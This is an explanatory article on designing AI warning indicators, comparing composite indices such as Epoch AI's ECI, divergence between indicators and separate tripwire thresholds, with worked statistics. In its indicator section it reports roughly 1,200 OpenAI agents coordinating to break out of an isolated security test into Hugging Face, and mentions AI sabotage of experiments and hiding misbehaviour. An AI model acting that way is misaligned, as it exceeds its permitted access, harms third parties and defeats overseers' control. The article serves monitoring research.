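# Composite AI warning indices and indicator divergence: two ways to raise an alarm

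## What an AI warning indicator is, and the ways to combine several

An AI warning indicator is a quantity that people track because they expect it to reflect how capable or dangerous AI systems have become. Examples include scores on exam-style tests, the amount of computation used to train a model, AI companies' sales, and the number of times a system has gone outside its assigned limits. Governments, research institutes and AI companies follow many indicators at once, and the readings often conflict. Someone then has to use the readings to decide whether to raise an alarm.

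One approach combines several indicators into a composite index, a single number calculated by a stated rule, and raises an alarm when that number jumps or starts changing faster. A second raises an alarm at divergence, a departure from the past relation between two or more indicators. A third, used in company safety policies, keeps the indicators separate and gives each its own threshold.

### What the warning is for

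Most of this monitoring is meant to detect two events. One is a sudden gain in a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful capability, and unexpected capabilities often come to light only after release. A skill can therefore exist for some time before any indicator registers it.

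The other event is AI speeding up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years. An indicator of this event therefore has to detect a change of pace, and a steep rise every year is not a warning in itself. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a wider term, recursive self-improvement, which also covers cases where AI merely multiplies the speed of progress and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. All of these could look much alike in their first months.

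To detect the onset, Chan and colleagues want data on how much of AI research AI systems carry out and how fast the field is advancing. Much of that data exists only inside the companies, though Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes an estimate of the share of its research work that AI completes.

### The main indicators

No single measurement is enough for either event. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research alone, because none tracks it perfectly and each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

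Benchmark scores are the most familiar indicator. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Scores are easy to collect and compare, but they become less useful over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report with text drafted by language models and checked by researchers, gives the history of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and human experts score around 90 percent. After that, many leading models scored in the high 80s, so close together that the test was hardly useful for comparing them. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises a model's score without improving its skill.

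The time horizon measures a model's capability in units of time rather than as a percentage. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Three indicators describe how developers make the models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues rate it among the more robust signals, but caution that compute is necessary for capability and does not guarantee it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the same score takes half as much compute as a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. Researchers infer efficiency by comparing the performance of models trained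 with different amounts of compute, so it is already a relation between two other indicators, compute and performance. Pretraining loss is the average error a language model makes when it predicts the next fragment of text during the first, and traditionally the largest, stage of its training. A lower loss means better prediction, but performance on a particular task may not improve evenly with it.

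Other indicators measure effects outside the laboratory. Revenue is what customers pay AI companies, and it depends on prices and habits as well as what the models can do. Productivity in real work is how much more people get done with AI than without it. This indicator matters most to economists but is one of the hardest to measure, because it requires a comparison with people doing similar work unaided. Incidents are cases in which a system did harm or acted outside its instructions. Chan and colleagues would track the number and severity of attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a security test, coordinated with one another and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such incidents are hard to dispute, but they provide a warning only after some of the damage has been done.

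### Alarm rules, false alarms and misses

An indicator becomes a warning only when it has an alarm rule, a stated condition under which the reading counts as a warning. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, under which the company will run "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" set low enough to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Many indicators have no such rule. Anthropic has reported figures on the role of AI in its development work, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the company has proposed no value at which those figures would trigger limits.

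An alarm rule can go wrong by raising an alarm that no event follows (a false alarm) or by failing to raise one before an event (a miss). Even a correct alarm may come too late to help, so people who run warning systems also track lead time, the interval between the alarm and the event.

The US National Weather Service has run such a system for decades, and its tornado warnings show how the three quantities trade off against each other. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 1986 to 2016. Over the first 26 years, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance rose from about a quarter to about 70 percent, while false alarms slowly became less common. In 2012 the Service shortened its default warning period, and Brooks and Correia infer from the pattern that it also began to care more about avoiding false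 alarms. False alarms then became less common, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning fell to about half in 2013–16, and the average lead time for those tornadoes fell from 18.8 minutes before the change to 15.6 after it.

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind their analysis, explains this by distinguishing how well a system can tell which storms will produce a tornado from how sure forecasters want to be before they issue a warning. If forecasters demand more certainty, they issue fewer false warnings but miss more tornadoes. Only better measurement, such as a sharper radar or a better model of the storm, reduces both errors together.

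How many false alarms are too many depends on how much harm they do. The Weather Service's official goals allow up to 71 percent of tornado warnings to be false alarms, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The limit is presumably that high because taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. The Service met its false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

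Drehmann and Juselius (2012) work out the same choice for banking crises in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft of the paper that the Bank for International Settlements published as *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013). In their analysis, the right threshold depends on how likely a crisis is, how much it would cost, how much of that cost early action would save, and what the action costs. If action costs little and a crisis would be ruinous, a regulator should accept many false alarms. If the indicator carries no information, the regulator should either always act or never act, and always acting amounts to a permanent rule such as a minimum capital requirement. They also argue that a warning can come too early, because curbs on a popular boom lose political support if the danger is far off. They therefore look for signals at least one year and at most five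 years ahead, and they prefer a signal that stays on to one that switches on and off.

The same paper could test its indicators against 25 crises in 27 economies, but AI has no comparable record. No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can count how many a given alarm rule would have caught or know its false alarm rate with any confidence. For now, the thresholds rest on judgement. One sensible adjustment is to set each threshold according to the response it triggers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-led effort to build very powerful AI, would set a lower threshold for reporting a capability than for treating the risk as unacceptable. A false alarm at the lower threshold then leads to a report and some meetings, while halting the project takes stronger evidence.

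### The three designs

The one-score design begins by putting the indicators on a common scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this for 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The alarm rule then compares the score with its baseline, the past trend used to judge whether the score has jumped. This design is attractive because errors in the individual indicators partly cancel. Coudert and Idier (2017), of the Bank of France, found that a weighted average of many crisis-prediction models did better than any single model or a handful of them.

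In the second design, the observer monitors the relationship between indicators. If capability has risen roughly in step with training compute for years, that relationship is the baseline, and a departure from it raises the alarm even if both indicators are at ordinary levels. Bank supervisors use an indicator based on a similar idea, the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of lending to national output has moved from its long-term trend. Drehmann and Juselius found that it gave good warning of crises up to five years ahead.

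The separate-triggers design gives every indicator its own threshold. An any-one-trigger rule raises an alarm when any single indicator crosses its threshold, while a k-of-n rule requires at least k of the n indicators to cross, for instance three out of five. Company safety frameworks mostly use what *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls "tripwire capabilities", each of which leads to a set response such as notifying the authorities or halting deployment. Chan and colleagues give an example that needs two signals at once, in which AI takes a growing part in high-stakes research decisions while defects in AI-produced work also increase. Either signal could have an innocent explanation, but both together would raise significant concerns.

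In a hypothetical year, benchmark scores climb twice as fast as before, training compute grows at its usual rate, and AI companies' revenue stops growing. Each indicator has a separate trigger that responds to growth well above that indicator's trend.

| Design | What the observer sees | Alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score, from benchmarks only | The score climbs at twice its old rate | Yes |
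| One score, averaging the growth of all three, each relative to its own past rate | Double, normal and zero average out to normal | No |
| Gaps between indicators | Capability has pulled ahead of compute, and also of revenue | Yes, on both gaps |
| Any one trigger | Capability has crossed its line | Yes |
| Two triggers out of three | One vote | No |

The two versions of the single score give opposite answers only because someone chose different inputs for each. The two gaps have a different problem, which is that they suggest opposite conclusions. Capability ahead of compute suggests better algorithms, possibly ones that AI helped to find. Capability ahead of revenue suggests that the test scores overstate how useful the models are, or that customers have yet to catch up. Both gaps would also open without any real gain in capability if the test questions had leaked into the training data.

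### Where the designs part

The averaging row in the table shows compensation, in which a high value in one part of an average offsets a low value in another. The main criticism of composite indices is that this hides changes that matter in practice. The tornado record contains a mild example. Until 2007, the official average lead time counted every tornado without advance warning as zero minutes, and the figure rose for years. Brooks and Correia separated the average into its parts and found that the whole long-term increase came from warning of more tornadoes, not from warning earlier. The official number was correct, but a reader who saw only that number could easily have concluded that forecasters were giving earlier warnings.

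Critics of the divergence approach object that many gaps between indicators are artefacts. Scores on a saturated benchmark flatten while the models keep improving, and scores on a contaminated one rise while the models do not improve. The gap also depends on the choice of baseline, so an observer who starts the trend in a different year may find none. How often divergences in AI data have reflected changes in the world rather than changes in measurement is an empirical question.

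Another dispute concerns regulation. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target, and it can apply even when only reputation is at stake. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. Companies would be more tempted to manipulate an indicator if crossing a threshold brought legal duties, so a design that works well as a private research tool may not work as a rule. The three designs can also be manipulated in different ways. A company could target whichever component of an average is easiest to change, manipulate the baseline of a gap, or stay just below a single threshold.

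The last dispute is over who acts on the result. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single one of these milestones changed policy dramatically. For that reason, and because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, they are wary of "trip wires" with automatic responses. They still want explicit triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger would require officials to reconsider their plans without dictating what they do next.

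## The case for one score, and how its parts are weighted

Supporters of a composite index point first to saturation, which made MMLU almost useless for comparing the best models within a few years. Benchmarks that are too hard can't distinguish between weak models either, because they all score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which both GPT and GPT-2 would score zero, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They write that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years. Either way, a single benchmark's record is too short to show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. A composite index can join benchmarks of increasing difficulty into one long series.

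An index also lets observers compare models that have no test in common, which is often the case because developers publish results for only some benchmarks. Building one takes little extra work. Epoch AI points out that its method uses only existing scores and needs no user votes or new test runs.

Averaging also reduces noise. A benchmark score depends partly on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and how much computation the model may use to answer. If ten benchmarks each carry an independent error of five points, the error in their average is only about 1.6 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of benchmarks. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that the benchmarks share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten is off by about 3.7 points, and adding more benchmarks can't bring that below 3.5. Developers produce shared errors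 when they tune their models to do well on benchmarks in general. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others.

The remaining argument for a single score is that someone who follows forty benchmarks can nearly always find one that supports the conclusion they already favour. A published formula prevents this. Someone still has to choose the benchmarks, though, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the selection. Developers also decide which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which include unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

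### Equal weights and compensation

The simplest formula gives every part the same weight. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use it to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, which they define as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total. They take the domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between people's test results.

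| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Processing speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but it doesn't show which abilities improved. Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing supplied 19 of the 30 extra points, while scores for processing speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change.

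Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 percent on processing speed and zero on memory storage earns 9 points for the pair, the same as a system that scores 90 percent on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds argues that these failures are not equivalent, because a generally intelligent system can be slow but must retain information from one session to the next.

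The objection doesn't apply at 100 percent, because a system can reach that score only with full marks in all ten domains. The definition of AGI therefore doesn't let strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. But anyone who uses the score as a warning has to interpret lower scores, and many different profiles can produce the same lower total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that psychological theory doesn't settle the matter either, since it fixes the list of domains but leaves their weights and the rule for combining them to whoever builds the score.

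One way to limit compensation is to replace the arithmetic mean of the n scores, which is their sum divided by n, with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. In the following example, two imaginary models have the same arithmetic mean across two skills, hacking and biology. The last two rows show the uneven model after it gains ten points in one skill or the other.

| Profile | Hacking | Biology | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
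| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven model | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Uneven model, better at hacking | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Uneven model, better at biology | 90 | 20 | 55 | 42.4 |

A ten-point gain adds the same amount to the arithmetic mean whichever skill it comes from, but in the geometric mean the gain in the weak skill counts almost eight times as much as the gain in the strong one. A drawback of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any points for memory storage, so a geometric version of the AGI score would be 0 for both and would show no progress between 2023 and 2025.

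The geometric mean suits a measure of generality, where a gap in one area should lower the score, but it is a poor choice for a danger index. The uneven model's 90 in hacking is dangerous regardless of what the model knows about biology, yet the geometric mean gives it a lower score than the even model. The maximum is the natural summary of danger, and it is 90 for the uneven model and 50 for the even one.

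A family of formulas called power means covers the whole range. The designer raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. Setting p at 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p close to 0 gives the geometric mean, and a very large p gives the maximum. With p at 2, the uneven model scores 64. The choice of p therefore determines how much compensation the index allows, and a very high p makes it nearly equivalent to the any-one-trigger rule.

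### Weights that an editor fixes

Equal weights make sense only if the parts matter equally. Many indices instead use weights that an editor has chosen for a purpose. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes indices for fields such as law, health care and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in the real tasks of that field, using categories modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. That rule is reasonable for a law firm choosing a model, but it would fail for warnings because the skills of most concern are rare in ordinary work and would get almost no weight.

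Fixed weights also cause trouble over time, because an editor has to replace components as they saturate, and index values from before and after a replacement are not comparable. Suppose an index averages four benchmarks on which a model scores 90, 80, 60 and 50, so the index is 70. The editor drops the first benchmark because most new models now do well on it, and adds a harder one on which the same model scores 20. The index falls to 52.5, although the model has not changed.

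Statisticians who maintain price indices deal with this by linking the old series to the new one. They calculate both versions for an overlapping period and rescale one to match the other. Here, that would mean multiplying the new values by 70/52.5, or about 1.33. This works only if the ratio is similar for every model, which it won't be if the new benchmark tests a different skill. Someone watching for a jump therefore has to check whether the version changed at the same time.

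### Weights from a statistical model

The ECI has no table of weights. Epoch AI estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, the WeirdML set of unusual machine-learning tasks and the ARC-AGI set of abstract puzzles. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only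 about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The formula resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a model as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Capability and difficulty can be estimated together, even though each is defined in terms of the other, because different models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks.

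In a small example, model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model B only a hard one, and model C both, and each benchmark has a slope of 1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model C scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units higher, and 50 percent on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult than the easy one. Model B scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B is therefore 3 units more capable than model A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that model A would score about 12 percent on the hard benchmark, which a researcher could check.

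Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, or about a fifth. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and found the values that minimised the squared gap between predicted and actual scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. To get a single set, they gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others, and one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

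Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent for every model, since scores near 0 or 100 percent provide little information about capability.

The formula implies the weights, although nobody sets them. A benchmark's influence on a model's capability estimate is roughly proportional to α² × p(1 − p) / s², where α is the benchmark's slope, p is the model's expected score and s is the benchmark's noise. With equal noise, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model near their shared difficulty, because its slope is steeper. A benchmark on which the model scores 99 percent counts about a twenty-fifth as much as it would at 50 percent. Saturated benchmarks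 therefore lose influence automatically, which is an advantage over fixed weights.

The model assumes that one number describes capability, so when a benchmark's results don't follow the common trend, the fit attributes the difference to noise and gives the benchmark less weight. This is right if the benchmark is badly made. But if it measures a separate skill that has started to change independently, the index discounts a change that an observer would want to know about.

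Other weights come from habits in the field. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight. Researchers have written many tests of mathematics and reasoning, and Ho and colleagues concede that their selection probably leans towards these. The selection measurably affects the results. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates capability from the benchmarks of one field at a time and explains how a model could score 155 in general but 160 for mathematics alone.

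The gap is widest for computer security. The general ECI includes almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate Cyber ECI. The general index would hardly move if a model became far better at breaking into networks but its other skills did not improve. A warning system is supposed to catch sudden gains like that. Some models in the cyber index, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have no general score.

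Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model whenever it adds data, so the scores of old AI models can shift slightly even if nobody has tested them again. This avoids the sudden break of a version change, but an alarm rule that depends on the exact slope of past scores has to account for revisions to those scores.

### How well the single score predicts

A single number might still be good enough if most abilities rise together, and so far they have. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, though the lowest was 0.46. Epoch AI notes that part of this correlation is automatic, because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

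A better test compares the scores with an outside measure. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the time horizons that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had measured for some of the same models. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest. The R², which measures how much of the variation the line accounts for, was 0.85. On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles with each gain of about 0.19 capability units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart in the paper's scores.

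Single benchmarks mostly did worse than the index. Twenty of the 38 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75, and SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, predicted worse than guessing the average. Six benchmarks beat the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each was compared on at most 13 models, and high correlations are easy to get with so few.

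This is decent evidence that the index ranks models sensibly, and it supports the claim that combining benchmarks works better than relying on any one of them. The evidence is weaker than 0.85 suggests, though. Newer models have both higher scores and longer time horizons, so two measures that only tracked release date would also correlate. The single benchmarks also cover a narrow range of models, which by itself lowers their R². We can infer little from this result about whether the index would detect a sudden change, which needs a separate test on simulated data.

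### Principal components

Another way to get weights from data is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one model to the next, so a test gets a high weight if its scores move together with those of many others. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with a third. The first component gives the two similar tests about 39 percent of the total weight each and the third about 22 percent. If the third is the only test of a dangerous skill, that skill gets less weight just because its scores are weakly correlated with the others.

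The method, applied to nearly the same data as the ECI, finds a first component that roughly matches the index and a second that Ho and colleagues mention as a sign that one number doesn't capture everything. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with four capability scores and human baselines. On its agentic axis, the best models are reaching the level of a skilled generalist around the summer of 2026, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. A single score would have to place the same models somewhere between those two results.

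### Expert judgement and risk indices

Experts have to grade quantities that no test can score. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, publishes an index of how responsibly AI companies behave. Seven outside reviewers assigned grades across 37 indicators in six categories for the 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025) converts letter grades into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

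How an index groups its indicators can set weights that nobody discussed. The institute's 2025 edition had 35 indicators, including ten on information sharing and four on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that escapes human control. Averaging the six categories would give existential safety a sixth of the total, while averaging the 35 indicators would give it about a ninth. Existential safety was the industry's weakest category in 2026, so the smaller weight would tend to raise companies' totals.

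An index can also group results into bands instead of averaging them. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 AI tools for biology and sorted them by colour. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were Red, for high concern, and 15 were Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. Bands lose detail, but they link each result to a response.

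Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs the index closest to a warning system for dangerous capabilities. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers and tracks four kinds of risk separately: cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score, which is based partly on how often the model refuses harmful requests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's launch post, defines a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. The frontier needs no weights because it doesn't trade capability against safety.

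The platform's headline figures track the highest Risk Index any model has reached so far. Over the year before the launch, that record rose 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biological risk, 17 percent for chemical risk and 50 percent for loss of control. Using the record prevents safe models from offsetting a dangerous one. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout, and an average over all models would have partly hidden the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk among xAI's Grok models. But a record can never fall, so it cannot show that developers have fixed a problem.

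The percentages depend heavily on the formula, which the launch post does not give. Suppose a model's capability rises from 60 to 80 while its safety score stays at 50 out of 100. One plausible index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety (0.5), and it rises by a third, from 30 to 40. Another plausible index subtracts safety from capability, and it triples, from 10 to 30.

Later results give some support to keeping the four risks apart. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. A single score would have blended these two trends. In August, a few weeks after Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform, the newsletter reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold. Some of that rise may come from the new version, which could be checked by scoring the same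 models under both versions.

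## How a single score raises an alarm

Frontier scores go up every year, so the alarm rules researchers have proposed for a composite index depend on how fast it rises rather than how high it is. A trend-break test searches the whole record for a date when progress sped up. A rate rule compares the most recent gain with a fixed past rate.

### Searching the record for a bend

Ho and colleagues designed a trend-break test for the capability scores behind the ECI. It works in four steps:

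1. Keep only the frontier models, those that had the highest score to date when they came out, and plot their scores against their release dates.
2. Draw two straight lines that meet at a break date, and choose the date and slopes that bring the lines as close as possible to the points.
3. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. The result is the slope ratio.
4. Raise an alarm if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold, in this case 2.

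In symbols, with t for time and τ for the break date:

score = a + b₁·t before τ, and a + b₁·τ + b₂·(t − τ) after τ

slope ratio = b₂ / b₁

Counting saturated benchmarks would not do instead. If four of them saturate within a few months, they may simply have been about equally hard.

Ho and colleagues checked the test's reliability on simulated data. In their example settings, 600 models come out over ten years, and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The benchmarks get harder at a steady rate, but the models begin to improve faster at a chosen date. The researchers add random noise and then check whether the test can detect the change from the benchmark scores alone.

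With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace two to three months after it began, provided that all models sped up. Detection came 27 percent sooner when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered. The test found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one, so even an explosive acceleration may not be obvious at once.

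False alarms are a bigger problem. When Ho and colleagues left the acceleration out of the simulated data, the test still raised an alarm 38 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and that the test never misses a doubling. In 100 such situations, the test would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones. An alarm would therefore raise the observer's estimate from 10 percent to only about 23 percent. That justifies taking a closer look, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but not halting a project.

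Part of the trouble is presumably that the test can place the break at any date, so it picks the date where chance has produced the largest bend. Soon after that date, the later line is also fitted to very few models. An observer who reruns the test after every release risks another false alarm each time. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics that controls the error rate when people check data repeatedly. They also point out that a real acceleration might be gradual, whereas the test assumes a single sharp break.

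### The bend of 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. Frontier models gained 0.352 capability units a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.95. The test raised no alarm because its threshold was 2, but it would have raised one with a threshold of 1.9. The test is so noisy that such a small difference means little, yet with a fixed threshold it can determine whether the test raises an alarm.

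Epoch AI estimates that scores on the ECI's public scale rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate uses scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI advises caution with any from before 2023. Growth in METR's time horizon also accelerated, but estimates of how much differ. Epoch AI finds a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024, while Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 75 percent acceleration.

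These estimates all benefit from hindsight. Ho and colleagues show that someone who extended the old trend in September 2024, five months after the break, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

Using a slope ratio also means assuming that the record consists of two straight lines. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Testing predictions is fairer than comparing fit, because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast poorly.

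They ran this comparison on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. WeirdML V2 showed none, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML V2 allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML record also includes only about a year of models from before the change, so a break would be hard to detect.

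Agreement among three out of four measures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measures overlap. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and all three benchmarks also feed into the ECI. Epoch AI cautions that the accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

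For the three accelerating measures, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Their line starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other line. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not settle on a precise growth rate.

A jump would explain why the apparent break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so the fit approximates one by bending earlier. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about 3 points in September is enough to move the apparent break back to April. The test can therefore detect a real change but misdate it, which could mislead anyone who uses the date to look for a cause.

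### The five-times rule

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rate rule, which needs no fitted break. The paper starts from the thresholds that AI companies had already published for automated AI research. OpenAI's is met when a model causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Google DeepMind's gives no number and refers to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

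Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that the companies had, in effect, already accepted. They chose progress at five times the baseline rate for at least three months. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to allow this, and three months at five times the usual pace yields as much extra progress as a year at double the pace, which is Anthropic's threshold. The rule compares two frontier models from the same company:

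r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

alarm if r / r₀ ≥ 5 and t_new − t_old ≥ 3 months

C is a model's score (they recommend using the ECI), t is the model's release date, and r₀ is the baseline rate. If the previous frontier model is less than three months old, the comparison uses an earlier one.

The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If progress sped up by 50 percent every year, it would reach about five times its original rate after four years. An observer who updated the baseline every year would miss that fivefold increase, because each year's rate would be only 1.5 times the previous year's.

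OpenAI's releases from GPT-4 to o1 make a useful test case. The main scores below are from Epoch AI's later data. The last column gives the slightly different values and uncertainty ranges that Epoch AI published earlier.

| Model | Release | ECI | Earlier value (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 127.3 (116.7–129.5) |
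| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 135.2 (129.7–139.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |

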